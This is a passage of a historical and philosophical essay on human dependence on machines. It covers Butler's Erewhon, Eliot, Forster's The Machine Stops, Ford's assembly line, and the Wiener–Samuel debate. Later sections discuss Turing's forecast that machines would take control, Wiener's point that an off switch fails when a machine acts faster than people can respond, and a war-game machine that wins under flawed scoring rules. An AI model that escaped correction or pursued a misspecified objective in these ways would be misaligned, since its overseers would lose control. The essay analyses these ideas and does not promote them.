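Butler has the author reply that the driver can choose to stop only "at certain points which have been fixed for him by others", or when something blocks the line. A driver between stations brakes if he sees a cow on the track, and he stops at the next station because the timetable requires it. He could also brake to admire the view, but he drives on because his masters supply his food and warmth, and he would lose both. The engine also runs only while it gets fuel and heat, so the author finds little difference between them, except that the driver is conscious of what he wants. The author says drivers hardly ever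 stop a train out of wantonness, and that if one did, somebody must have misjudged either the inducements or the man.

Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, names signals, training, wages and the threat of dismissal as influences on a real train driver of the period. Atmore adds that a railway company would repair a faulty engine and return it to service, but a driver who misbehaved lost his livelihood and might go to prison.

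The author treats two separate claims as one. The first is determinism, the view that every action follows inevitably from earlier causes. If this is true, it applies equally to the passengers, the company chairman and the driver on his day off, so it cannot show that a driver at work is less free than they are. The second is that the driver's employer decides where he may stop and will dismiss him if he disobeys. This is subordination in the ordinary sense, and it would remain even if human choices had no prior causes. But the driver is subordinate to the railway company, not to the locomotive, which needs coal, water and oil but has no preference about where it stops.

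It is harder to say whether the company is any freer than its driver. The author asks whether there is "no spontaneity on the part of those who drive the driver", but the narrator finds the answer obscure and leaves it out, though the question is important. The directors could add a stop or slow the service, much as Robert Gardner shortened the day at his mills by an hour, but only as far as passengers and rival lines would tolerate. The treatise also considers only a driver who stops alone. If every driver on the line stopped together, the company might have to negotiate.

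### Does the case need conscious machines?

Much of chapter 23 argues that machines might become conscious. An observer of the early earth, when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust, would have thought consciousness could never arise there, but it did. A potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots towards the window, which Butler calls "low cunning". The author argues that either such behaviour involves some consciousness, in which case engines may contain the beginnings of it, or conscious people descended from things that had none, in which case conscious machines could descend from machines that have none.

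Atmore reads the potato as a deliberate absurdity, aimed at people who infer conscious intention from any behaviour that serves a purpose. He also finds the treatise inconsistent, because its author has engines churlishly refuse to work when he wants them to seem alive, but denies that anyone has free will when he wants people to seem mechanical.

Neither problem does much damage to the argument about dependence, because most of it works equally well for engines with no inner life.

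| Claim | What it requires | Conscious machines needed? |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot live without machines | A food supply and a population that depend on them | No |
| Machines work only while people serve them | Fuel, wear and breakdown | No |
| People who neglect machines fall behind | Rivals who do not neglect them | No |
| People help machines reproduce | Someone who builds and copies them | No |
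| Machines improve faster than bodies | Continuing invention | No |
| The change provokes no resistance | Habit and material comfort | No |
| Machines rule people and gain by it | Machines with aims and interests | Yes, or something close to it |

The author needs machines to be conscious only when he moves from claiming that people serve them to claiming that they rule people. Atmore considers parasitism central to the case. People and machines begin by benefiting each other, and people end up surviving only because the machines spare them. But a machine can spare people only if it could have chosen otherwise. If engines have no aims, people may still starve when the engines stop, but the engines were not sparing them before that. Any master is then a person, a company or, on William Clare Roberts's reading of Marx, the market.

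In chapter 25 of *Erewhon*, some people welcome the prospect of machine rule. They say that machines "will rule us with a rod of iron, but they will not eat us". They argue that machines will look after people because machines will need people to feed them, repair them and help make new ones. They add that most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing more cheaply. Butler had offered a similar reassurance under his pseudonym in 1863, but in 1872 he attributed it to people with whom the Erewhonian author has "nothing in common".

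The author's reply is weak, probably on purpose. He feels as much horror at the idea that machines might supersede his race as he would at learning that his remote ancestors were not human, a discovery that would cost him all his self-respect. Anyone persuaded by Darwin already believed that their remote ancestors were not human. The author himself had relied on evolution two chapters earlier to argue that machines could become conscious.

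The opponents' own words support a better reply. They expect people to be happy "so long as" people remain profitable to the machines. People would then be in the position of a horse, which lives well while its owner needs a horse but has no say in how long that need lasts. Philip Pettit's objection to unchecked power applies here without any appeal to human dignity.

### Two remedies

In 1863 Butler called for "war to the death" against machines, urging people to destroy every one of them and return to "the primeval condition of the race". He argued that if this was impossible, the impossibility proved that human servitude had already begun.

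That reply makes the claim very hard to test, because it holds that people who can destroy their machines ought to do so and that people who cannot are already slaves. Butler also treats the inability to survive without something as obedience. The Erewhonian author says that machines are hardly less necessary to civilisation than air is to the body, but nobody regards breathing as servitude. Air differs from coal or a railway, however, because nobody sets terms for supplying it. Butler's closing complaint, that people acquiesce in their bondage, describes another condition, in which people could give machines up but do not want to.

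Butler's Erewhonian author abandons the idea of destroying all machines. People would die out within weeks without them, he says, so they can destroy only the machines they can spare. He proposes to stop mechanical progress immediately and destroy every improvement made in the last three hundred years. He would have preferred to go back another two hundred, but he accepts that he must compromise.

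Even the smaller remedy, giving up steam, would be severe. The author expects its sudden loss to bring anarchy on a scale never known before, but he accepts "much present suffering" to avoid something worse. His remarks on population also give a reason to act early that doesn't depend on whether machines have minds. In the country that can feed 10 million people without steam, stopping the engines when the population is 12 million leaves 2 million too many to feed. At 20 million, it leaves 10 million too many. As long as the population keeps growing, giving up steam would do more harm with each generation that waits.

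### The Erewhonians and the mangle

In Butler's account, the Erewhonians destroyed the inventions of the previous 271 years. All parties agreed on this figure after arguing for several years over a mangle, a laundry machine with rollers that was popular with washerwomen. They eventually ruled it dangerous, and a limit of 271 years was just long enough to include it.

With a cut-off date, officials don't have to judge every invention separately. The Erewhonians lost that advantage by arguing for years about one machine and then fitting the date to it. They also stopped 29 years short of the three hundred years the author had called for, although he had warned that anything less would be insufficient. Age is also a poor measure of how much people depend on a machine. A washerwoman without a mangle can still wring clothes by hand, even if it strains her wrists, but a farmer would find it much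 harder to give up the plough, which is far older.

After the date was agreed, the machinists and anti-machinists fought a civil war that lasted many years and is said to have halved the population. Professors at the Erewhonian universities insisted that the anti-machinists use every known improvement in the art of war, and new weapons appeared during the fighting. The anti-machinists therefore sped up the mechanical progress they wanted to end in order to win, and refusing to do so would have been very risky. After their victory they wrecked the more complicated machines and burned the engineers' workshops and every treatise on mechanics. They treated their opponents so harshly that no opposition survived.

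The ban is still in force when the narrator arrives, and the Erewhonians have long been used to life without the machines. The author had feared that custom would reconcile people to machines, but in his own country it had the opposite effect. Scholars study the fragments as English antiquarians study flint arrowheads, with no thought of using them. The law still punishes possession. Erewhon sends sick people to prison, and the narrator learns that having a watch is almost as serious an offence as having typhus.

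The narrator thinks the Erewhonians are a gullible people who ruined themselves over machinery because a philosopher out-argued them. He is not a disinterested judge, since once back in England he invites investors to fund an armed expedition up the river to Erewhon, which has no gunpowder. If the inhabitants resist, he expects to capture as many as he likes, and he plans to hire them out to sugar growers in Queensland. The Erewhonians had stopped competing with one another to build better machines, but they had no agreement with outsiders to do the same.

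## Victorian answers to Butler: machines as limbs, servants or successors

In *Erewhon*, only one writer seriously tries to answer the treatise against machines, and the Erewhonians decide that he has lost the argument. Butler had made that writer's case himself seven years earlier in "Lucubratio Ebria", roughly "tipsy night thoughts". He wrote it in London, and *The Press* in Christchurch printed it in July 1865. In it, he argued that "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself, was mistaken to treat machines as living things that would triumph over people.

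Butler seems to have taken the answer more seriously than the original argument. In his May 1872 letter to Darwin, he called the theory that machines would supplant people "obviously absurd". In a 1901 preface, he recalled that the view in the second article had led him to *Life and Habit*, his 1877 book on inherited habit, whose theory he still believed.

### Machines as extra limbs

In the 1865 article, an ape learns to carry a stick, and over millions of years the habit accustoms its descendants to walking upright. They find that the stick also works as a lever, and so learn that they can use limbs outside their own bodies. Butler called the result a "machinate mammal", which adds to its limbs by forethought, while other animals have to wait for chance variation. The Erewhonian who defends machines gives the example of a man digging with a spade. The shaft is an extra bone in his arm,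 and the iron plate is a new kind of hand. On this view, people have no more reason to fear machines than to fear their own limbs.

Atmore explains the reasoning behind the image of machines as limbs. Opponents of machines ask whether machinery will invade humanity, but the question makes no sense if the two were never separate. A 2014 entry on the scholarly website Critical Posthumanism points out that both Erewhonian writers nevertheless assume that people control machines, or ought to. It finds a different view in the treatise's remark that the human soul is itself "a machine-made thing". If tools have shaped how people think, calling a tool a limb does not show that its user fully controls it.

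A more practical difficulty with the limb image is that people may not own the machines they use. Butler called the railway train a "seven-leagued foot which five hundred may own at once", but the passengers have only bought tickets, and the company decides where the train goes, when it leaves and what the journey costs. Butler noticed this, and in the novel the Erewhonian says that sharing limbs is open to anyone with enough "community of soul" to afford the fare. Unlike a real leg, this limb can also be taken away by its owner. If the company closes a branch line, the people who relied on it lose the limb whether or not they have looked after it.

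Butler also thought that money decides how many of these mechanical limbs a person has. In 1865 he claimed that the main varieties of human being were now the rich and the poor. Only a rich colonist, for example, could sail home to England whenever he liked. Butler proposed to measure people by the horsepower they could pay to set in motion, which made the Rothschilds, the banking family, "the most astonishing organisms that the world has ever yet seen". The Erewhonian writer adopts this classification, though he also worries that machines will make people too equal, because weak people will survive and pass on their weakness. Machines could make the weak and the strong more equal while still dividing the rich from the poor, since an umbrella keeps a weak chest as dry as a strong one, but only a millionaire can hire a special train.

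According to Butler, a really well-developed specimen of the race has "a large box upon wheels, two horses, and a coachman". If the carriage is its owner's limb, then so is the coachman, who is a person, and a weaver in a mill is the mill owner's limb in the same sense. Atmore makes a related point about the narrator's scheme to send captured Erewhonians to Queensland, which relies on steamships, telegraphs, credit and rifles. These extend the investors' reach, while the captives travel as cargo. The limb theory gives a good reason not to think of machinery as a foreign race, but it does not account for people who serve as part of someone else's equipment.

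### Machines as servants

The treatise itself reports another objection, that machines exist only because they are useful and people abandon any that stop being so. On this view, a steam engine is "only a more economical kind of horse", and machines must always remain people's inferiors. The point about abandonment is true of particular designs, such as the net frames that makers left half-built in Babbage's day.

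Butler has the treatise's author reply that the servant gradually becomes the master, and that machines "serve that they may rule". The phrase attributes a plan to the machines, but the argument doesn't require one. Suppose everyone in a household has forgotten how to cook. They depend on cooks, but they still choose the dinner and can replace a cook who is insolent. They lose that control only if every cook in town insists on the same terms. The owners of machines can combine in this way, although the machines themselves cannot.

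The author never says how to recognise when the servant has become the master, and his phrase "imperceptible approaches" suggests that nobody could. But a conflict between them would reveal it. If the household wants to eat at eight and the cooks want to serve at six, the time dinner is served shows who is in charge.

Another passage in the treatise gives a better reason to doubt the objection. Butler has its author say that a person thinks and feels as he does "through the work that machines have wrought upon him". An astronomer wants to study the moons of a distant planet because a telescope has revealed them. A clerk who moves to a suburb when the railway opens will then want a train at eight every morning. The railway helped to create the want it serves, so his satisfaction proves little either way. Creating a want does not amount to control, just as a cook who gives a family a taste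 for curry does not control the household. The clerk has more to worry about if the fare doubles and he can no longer afford to live near his office.

### Kept as well as horses

*The New Gulliver* (1872), in The Spectator, compared the satire of *Erewhon* with that of Jonathan Swift, whose hero visits a country where rational horses are superior to brutish humans. In his 1863 letter, Butler had already imagined machines keeping people as people keep horses. He hoped the machines would be kind because each side would need the other. He argued that if every animal in Britain died and foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be fearful, and that machines would be at least as badly off without people and so would treat them well.

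People also depend on sheep, and they eat them. Butler claimed that meat-eating has added far more to the happiness of animals than it has taken away, and noted that machines could not eat people. But an owner who depends on an animal has a reason to keep it fit for use, which may or may not suit the animal. In 1863 Butler wrote that we give animals what "experience teaches us to be best for them", and in 1872 he changed this to what "we believe to be the best for them". The later wording is more accurate, because the owner judges what is good for the animal and the animal cannot challenge that judgment. The treatise's author also doubts that it would ever be safe to trust "the moral sense of any machine".

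Butler has the defenders of machine rule ask why people should refuse greater comfort merely because somebody else gains more from the arrangement. This is a reasonable point about welfare. Starving hand-loom weavers would have had good reason to accept better food and clothing from almost anyone.

A benefit can leave people subordinate if someone else can take it away. Robert Gardner could have restored the hour he cut from his weavers' working day whenever he chose, but no mill owner could repeal the Ten Hours Act. A weaver might have enjoyed the free hour equally under either arrangement, but the Act made her less subordinate to the owner. The objection that a steam engine is a more economical kind of horse was meant to reassure people. It offers little comfort to those who hope machines will keep them as people keep horses, because it implies that a horse can be replaced by something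 more economical.

### Who chooses the machines?

The American botanist Asa Gray, a colleague of Darwin's, compared technology with evolution before Butler did. In July 1860 he imagined sailors giving an old boat a new rig or rudder. As *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts, Gray said that if boats could "engender", or breed, their offspring would inherit such changes. People would choose the best boats for each purpose and the others would go out of use, a process Gray called natural selection even though people did all the selecting. In this way, one early boat would give rise to skiffs, sloops and scows.

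Atmore finds the same blurring of natural and artificial selection in Darwin and thinks Butler was making fun of it. Atmore also objects more broadly to arguments by analogy, which infer that two things alike in some ways are probably alike in others. The theologian William Paley reasoned that animals are as complex as machines and must therefore have had a designer. Butler used the same likeness to argue that machines might come to life. Since the likeness can support such different conclusions, a reader has to check whether machines and animals are alike in the way each argument requires.

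Butler's argument depends on who does the selecting. In 1910 an American newsletter, *Century Path*, objected to an article by the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald that treated machines and organisms as evolving in the same way. *Babbage Meets Darwin* summarises the objection as being that technology changes only because people consciously choose what to keep. Butler had allowed for human selection from the start. Breeding cattle does not make farmers subject to them, and if people choose machines as freely as a breeder chooses bulls, machines seem unlikely to rule them.

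But breeders are not always free to choose which traits they breed for. A landowner who keeps cattle for pleasure can breed for handsome horns, but a farmer with rent to pay has to breed for beef or milk. Competition can constrain mill owners in the same way. Suppose ten owners can choose between a slow, quiet loom and a fast, noisy one, and seven prefer the quiet loom. If customers don't mind paying slightly more for its cloth, about seven mills will use it. If customers buy only the cheapest cloth and the fast loom makes it more cheaply, those seven must switch or close, and after some years every mill uses the fast loom although most of the original owners preferred the quiet one.

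Someone chose to buy every loom in that example, yet the owners' preferences had no effect on the result. Conscious choice therefore defeats Butler's argument only where people can choose differently and stay in business. Harrup could have bought a clock and stayed in business, but a net maker who stopped his frames every night might have gone out of business. Like the fine in the two-firm game, a speed limit binding all ten mills would make the seven owners' preference matter again, a remedy that animals under natural selection don't have.

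### Air, farming and language

In his 1863 letter Butler also argued that if people cannot give machines up, "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". Air is a counterexample, since people cannot give it up but are not its servants. Farming is a better test of the argument, because a large population could not live without it and it requires constant work. Cows need milking before dawn and ripe crops must be harvested before they spoil, whatever the farmer would prefer. Farming has also allowed the population to grow, as Butler said steam had.

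Even so, the farmer gets up early to milk the cows because people want the milk. A community can also switch from wheat to barley, share the early milking or change who owns the fields. A tenant whose lease forbids any change is subordinate to the landlord rather than to the wheat.

Language is harder still to give up, and every speaker has to follow rules they did not make. Someone who made up their own word for bread would have trouble buying any. But speakers change their language together all the time, and they need it to object to anything, including its rules. If a government allows only a foreign language in its courts, people who cannot speak it are subordinate to the government.

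Butler could reply that air, farming and language are all masters, but then anything people need would count as a master, and calling machines masters would mean only that people need them. These counterexamples show that the difficulty of giving up machines cannot by itself prove servitude, though they do not show that people are free of machines. The reason people cannot give up machines also matters. An agreement to stop together could release people who are only afraid to stop using machines first, but it could not feed people who would starve without them.

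### George Eliot's machines

The hope that people will be kept like horses assumes that machines will always need people to maintain them. But Butler had written in 1863 that machines would depend on people entirely "until" their reproductive organs had developed in some way that was still hard to imagine.

*Babbage Meets Darwin* describes a thought experiment that Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of neoclassical economics, wrote for a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867. He imagined a machine that learns from experience and can make others like itself. The copies would vary slightly, and those best at supplying themselves with fuel would tend to run longest. Natural selection could then work on machines without any human breeder. Marshall thought that a powerful enough machine might "dig for its own coal in places where coal was never heard of". Such a machine would replace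 Butler's colliers as well as the engineers.

The novelist George Eliot brought this idea to a wider public in her 1879 essay "Shadows of the Coming Race". Butler thought she had "cribbed" it from *Erewhon*, but *Babbage Meets Darwin* calls it quite possible that she reached it independently, since she had read Darwin's *Origin* within days of its publication. In the essay, the narrator talks with an optimistic friend called Trost, the German word for consolation. Trost likes to say that machines will soon do all the unpleasant work. The narrator has watched a machine at the Bank of England weigh gold sovereigns and reject the light ones, and wonders whether such machines will eventually replace people altogether.

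Trost replies that machines are slaves and extensions of the human body, that each new one takes more skill to build and run, and that they would stop if people did. The narrator objects that Trost also believes machines need less attention as they improve. If so, they may eventually reach what Eliot calls "conditions of self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction", and then they would not stop when people did.

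In the narrator's forecast, machines displace the less skilled first and eventually the most skilled. With little left to do, most people grow feeble. The ingenious few wear themselves out trying to follow what the machines discover, and at last "subside like the flame of a candle in the sunlight". Eliot's machines replace people and carry on without consciousness, whereas Butler had spent much of his treatise arguing that engines might one day become conscious.

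Trost makes the serious objection that machines free people from drudgery for more demanding thought, and he expects the instruments themselves to provide enough of it for many generations. The narrator doubts that everyone is fit for such work. They disagree about whether human work will keep moving to harder tasks or eventually run out, a question nobody could settle in 1879. The narrator admits that nobody really believes the premises of the forecast.

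Eliot also leaves out the machines' owners. Long before machines could do without people altogether, somebody would presumably own the ones that needed no attendants and sell what they made, while people who lived by tending machines lost their wages. Those people would not be subordinate to machines as Butler's stokers were, because no machine would need their labour. But they would also lack the bargaining power of colliers and engine drivers in Butler's day, who could stop the trains by striking.

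## Assembly lines, Forster's Machine and Wiener's warning about speed, 1909 to 1964

George Eliot had asked what would become of people if machines could repair themselves. Thirty years later, in *The Machine Stops* (1909), the English novelist E. M. Forster imagined a population that relied on a self-repairing machine until its repair equipment failed. Unlike Butler's stoker, who tended one engine and could see when its fire was low, Forster's characters live inside the system they depend on, and none of them understands how all of it works.

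In Forster's story, each person lives alone in a small underground room and presses buttons for food, music, baths and literature. Vashti, who lectures on music from her armchair, knows several thousand people, nearly all of them through a screen and speaking-tubes. She finds her bed too large, but beds are the same size all over the world, and offering a different size would require vast alterations to the Machine. Air-ships fly empty because it is easier to keep the service running than to stop it.

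### How the Machine fails

The Mending Apparatus does the repairs. Vashti's son Kuno discovers how thorough it is when he climbs to the surface through an old ventilation shaft left by the workmen who built the city. The Apparatus closes the gap he made in the tunnel. Then long white tubes, which he takes for worms, drag him back underground along with every loose fern and branch they can reach.

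By this point in Forster's story, nobody understands the whole Machine. Its designers left full directions, but each of their successors mastered only a portion. People serve the Machine with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence", because the better they know their own duties, the less they understand their neighbours'. Specialisation like this becomes dangerous when a fault spreads from one person's job to another's and nobody can trace it. It need not be dangerous otherwise, since a railway signalman can work safely without knowing how to build a boiler.

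When Vashti hears gasping sighs in her music, she complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair. She threatens to go to the Central Committee, but it accepts complaints only through the committee she is complaining about. She asks whether anyone else has complained, and the officials refuse to answer. Users therefore cannot find out whether others have the same problem, which they would need to know before they could act together.

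After a while Vashti accepts the sighs as part of the melody. Others get used to mouldy artificial fruit, stinking bath water and bad rhymes from the poetry machine. Each adjustment is reasonable if people compare today only with yesterday. A lamp that lost 1% of its brightness every week would look the same from one week to the next, but after a year it would be about 41% dimmer.

Then the beds fail to appear, all over the world. People suspect an enemy of meddling until the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending. A popular lecturer asks everyone to wait patiently for it to recover. A second apparatus could have repaired the first, but the second would also have needed repair, and two machines could repair each other only until both broke down together. At some point a person has to be able to make the repairs, and in Forster's world nobody can. Officials ask the inhabitants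 of Sumatra to learn how the central power station works, but the station is in France. The communication system fails, then the light and the air, and the people die in their rooms and tunnels.

They had also given up their means of escape. Years earlier the authorities had abolished respirators, which people needed to breathe on the surface, and almost nobody objected because almost nobody went there. The abolition did not affect most people at the time, but it meant they would lose far more if the Machine stopped. Near the end, Vashti's door still opens because it hangs on a simple hinge with no connection to the power station.

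In Forster's story, lost skill and a committee that promises repairs it cannot carry out would be enough to cause the collapse, even if the Machine had no will. Kuno, however, says of the Machine that "we cannot make it do our will now" and thinks it would let people die if it could work without them. Forster chose conditions that made disaster likely, with one machine for the whole earth and no independent supply, so his story cannot show how often such failures happen.

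Forster's story does show that dependence can become total without competition, the second of Butler's two processes. People stay in the Machine because they are comfortable, because they fear direct experience, and because the punishment for disobedience is exposure to the outer air. A rival system might have saved some of them by giving them somewhere else to go. As he dies, Kuno tells his mother that exiles are living on the surface. He is the only witness, but if he is right, the authorities had exaggerated how much everyone needed the Machine.

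### Ford's assembly line

Few of Forster's characters have to keep up with the Machine, but keeping up with the assembly line became a large part of the job in Henry Ford's Detroit car factory. Raff and Summers report in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (1986) that about two thirds of the workforce in 1910 were foremen or skilled mechanics, who shaped and fitted roughly made parts from outside workshops. Ford had decided in 1908 to build only the Model T, and he wanted its parts made accurately enough to need no fitting. The company installed its first moving assembly lines in April 1913 and extended them to the final assembly of the chassis in October.

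Each worker now stayed in one place and did a small task as the car came past. According to The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, building a Model T took 12½ hours before these experiments and 93 minutes after them, presumably counting only final assembly. Raff and Summers point out that even at the end of 1913, most of Ford's production workers were not on a moving line. But the lines used up parts at a steady rate, so the machine shops increasingly had to keep pace with them.

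A Yale engineering student who spent a summer at the plant some years later thought most jobs took five to ten minutes to learn. One labourer said that if he kept putting on Nut No. 86 for 86 more days, he would be "Nut No. 86 in the Pontiac bughouse", meaning the asylum.

In 1913 Ford had to hire 50,448 men to maintain an average workforce of 13,623, a turnover rate of 370%. Rates of 200% were common in Detroit, so the assembly line does not account for all of Ford's turnover. Most workers who left never formally resigned. Of the roughly 7,300 who left in March, 71% had missed five days in a row. On an average day, a tenth of the workforce was also absent, and the company had to put 1,300 or 1,400 people in jobs they had not done before.

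The company first tried smaller reforms. In October 1913 it raised wages by 15%, simplified the pay scales and ended foremen's power to fire workers at will. Turnover fell that month but apparently rose sharply again in November and December. On 5 January 1914 Ford announced that he would cut the working day from nine hours to eight and raise qualifying workers' minimum daily pay from about $2.34 to $5.

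| Year | Average workforce | Workers who left | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 13,623 | 50,448 | 370% |
| 1914 | 12,115 | 6,508 | 54% |
| 1915 | 18,028 | 2,931 | 16% |

More workers stayed partly because of the higher pay and partly because Detroit was entering a recession, which Raff and Summers think may explain up to half of the fall in turnover between 1913 and 1914. They also calculate that lower turnover saved the company only about 16 cents per worker per day in training costs, or around 6% of what the raise cost.

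Ford got most of his return on the raise from harder work. William Klann, a production foreman, recalled the managers saying they wanted twice as much work for twice the wages. "On the assembly lines, we just simply turned up the speed of the lines," he said. Between December 1913 and December 1914, the labour cost of a Model T chassis rose 43%, from $17.03 to $24.39, although minimum daily pay had more than doubled. The total cost of the chassis fell slightly. New production methods contributed to these savings, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the raise or of the faster line.

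Economists use the term "efficiency wage" for pay above the going rate that earns back its cost through better work. Raff and Summers think the five-dollar day broadly fits this idea. In *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*, Raff (2009) agrees that Ford paid more than his workers could have earned elsewhere, but finds several efficiency-wage theories implausible as explanations for the higher pay.

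The turnover figures are weaker evidence than they appear that the workers forced Ford to pay more, because men were already queuing for jobs outside the plant in 1913 and he could replace anyone who left. Steady attendance was harder to secure, and he needed it because on a line one slow or inexperienced worker holds up the next. Raff and Summers suggest that the company may have been bargaining tacitly with its workers as a group. The men could put pressure on the company without organising a strike, because thousands of them quitting separately made the line expensive to run.

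Ford's workers gained an hour a day and far more money, but the company still decided how fast they worked. Leaving also became harder, because a man who gave up $5 a day for a job at $2.34 lost more than half his income. Another Ford worker joked that it would have taken a rifle to separate the average employee from the payroll. Baldwin measures dependence by the value of what people would forgo by leaving, and by that measure the raise made the workers more dependent on Ford. It also gave the company a reason to inspect their homes. Its Sociological Department sent investigators to check that workers were clean, sober and saving money before they could receive the full $5.

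A skilled mechanic named Charles Madison moved from the Dodge factory to Ford, then went back because the work at Ford left him too tired to read or go to a play. Dodge was glad to have him, but an unskilled immigrant had no comparable alternative. Those who stayed had a little control over the pace. S. B. Mathewson's 1931 study found that even car workers with highly routine jobs could agree among themselves to hold back output. But they did this secretly, and the foreman still controlled the speed of the line. The workers were subordinate to the company, and the moving line let the company change everyone's pace at once.

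### Turing and Wiener return to Butler

On Ford's line, someone could still watch the work and turn the speed down. Electronic computers made it harder to assume that a person could follow what a machine was doing. The English mathematician Alan Turing discussed this prospect in about 1951 in a BBC radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He expected thinking machines to outstrip people quickly, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, people should expect machines to take control in the way Butler had mentioned in *Erewhon*. He relied on Butler's premise about rapid improvement, but not on Butler's points about coal, stokers or competing firms.

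Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In a lecture published in *Science* in May 1960, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he disputed the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Many took this belief to mean that people could always intervene, and so dismissed Butler's predictions. Wiener replied that Butler's machines had involved only power, whereas some machines now did a certain amount of thinking.

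Wiener accepted that people could probably understand any machine they built, sooner or later, but warned that the machine might finish its task first, leaving their criticism too late to be useful. This could happen even if the machine were no cleverer than its operator. For comparison, a car at 60 miles an hour travels 88 feet in a second. If the driver takes a second to react and a wall is 80 feet away, the car hits it before the driver touches the brake, even though the brake works.

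The same reasoning applies to any system with an off switch. The switch is useless if the harm is done before the operator can receive information, understand it, decide what to do and act. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which a patient's muscles are sound but no longer send signals about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand. Similarly, a person can lose control of a machine for lack of information while still having the strength to stop it.

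In one of Wiener's examples, the problem builds slowly. The owner of an automatic bottle factory sets it to produce as much as possible, and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day more than he can sell. If the sales figures take 180 days to reach him, he will have 1.8 million unsold bottles. If they take 30 days, he will have 300,000. He could reduce the damage by running the factory more slowly or by getting the figures sooner.

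The owner could also install a device that stops production when the warehouse is full. It would probably work well, but it would act only on a fault that somebody had foreseen, and he would have to know if the device itself had failed. Automatic safeguards bring back the problem of Forster's Mending Apparatus. They can still be worth having, because a simple cut-off is much easier to inspect than the factory it protects.

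Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure of its purpose beforehand. He illustrated this with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because it obeys. He also thought it likely that armed forces would use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. No such machine could learn from real nuclear wars, so it would have to train on war games. If the scoring rules left out something the country cared about, the machine might choose a strategy that counted as a win under those rules but destroyed the country.

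Speed in this sense differs from subordination. The bottle maker has lost money, but nobody dictates terms to him, and next year he can run the factory by hand. His position would be worse if slower production meant losing customers to faster rivals, a problem traders in financial markets would later face in fractions of a second. To keep up, he would have to give up the time he needed to judge what the machinery was doing.

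Wiener also compared machines to slaves. He argued that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He imagined a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman, and thought the Greek must often have ended up steering his master. The comparison works less well than the one with ataxia, because the Greek had wishes of his own. But even if a machine has no wishes, a master who cannot understand its advice can only accept or reject it, and rejecting it becomes harder each time earlier advice proves right.

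### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. He argued that anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or hold that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Butler's Erewhonian author had taken the view that people are mechanical when he compared the engine driver to his engine.

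Samuel's own checkers (draughts) program, described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), is a fair test of his claim. The program looked several moves ahead and compared the positions it might reach. Wiener explains that a learning program of this kind scores a position by weighted features, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. From time to time it reviews past games and adjusts the weights to fit the games it won.

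Suppose one move gains a piece but leaves the player with one fewer option next turn, while another gains no piece but adds two options. If a piece counts for 4 points and an option for 1, the first move scores 3 and the second scores 2, so the program takes the piece. If past games lead it to count both at 2 points, the first move scores 0 and the second scores 4, so it chooses the second move. The programmer wrote the rule for adjusting the point values but did not choose the new values or the move.

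According to Wiener, such programs could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. They remained clumsy in the endgame because they followed the same strategy throughout. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* describes the single win by Samuel's program against Robert Nealey, in a publicised 1962 match, as historic but says people came to exaggerate it. Even so, a programmer who loses to his own program has not foreseen all its moves.

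Samuel's claim about intentions passes this test. He gave the program its only aim, winning at checkers, and every move followed from his rules. But he could specify the rules completely without knowing what they would produce, much as a person can write down a long multiplication without knowing the answer. Wiener's warning concerned this difference between knowing the rules and knowing their results, because a machine with no will of its own can still do something its maker did not expect and would have prevented.

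Wiener overstated his side too. He wrote that these programs escaped their makers' "completely effective control", but Samuel could switch his checkers program off between moves, change its rules or refuse to play. He could think for as long as he liked, and nothing happened if he lost. His program shows that a machine can surprise its designer, but not that the surprise will be harmful or too quick to stop. That depends on what the machine controls and how long people have to respond.

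The war game is a harder case for Samuel, because there the machine would be following its programmer's instructions exactly. If those instructions leave out national survival, the machine could sacrifice it while doing only what it was told. Samuel could fairly say that the fault lay with whoever wrote the scoring rules. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) objected to people "flaying the computer for man's failings". He still thought Wiener's fears largely unjustified, though he acknowledged that computers had developed far beyond what Wiener had foreseen in the early 1950s. Samuel was concerned with who was to blame, as Marx had been when he distinguished machinery from the capitalists who used it, whereas Wiener was asking whether anyone would understand the mistake in time to correct it.

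Wiener returned to the subject in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a book about cybernetics and religion whose title refers to the golem, a clay servant of Jewish legend. In a closing passage that The Marginalian (2019) quotes, he wrote that machines may help people, but only "at the cost of supreme demands upon our honesty and our intelligence". He warned readers not to expect a "comfortable hammock" in which robot slaves would wait on them. Forster's Vashti spends her life waited on in much this way, and she is helpless when the Machine stops.

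In 1960 Wiener argued that people's understanding of their machines should develop in step with the machines' performance. That would require steady work from people who would have no fault to correct on most days. An owner who bought an automatic factory to save on wages would have little reason to pay them, at least until something went wrong.

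## Technology as a system with its own direction: Ellul, Mumford, Illich and Winner, 1954 to 1983

Norbert Wiener warned that particular machines might act before anyone understood them. Jacques Ellul, who taught law at the University of Bordeaux, argued more broadly that technology, which for him included methods that involve no machine, develops by its own requirements and that people adapt to it. The American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) took up Ellul's idea and named it in the title of his book, *Autonomous Technology*.

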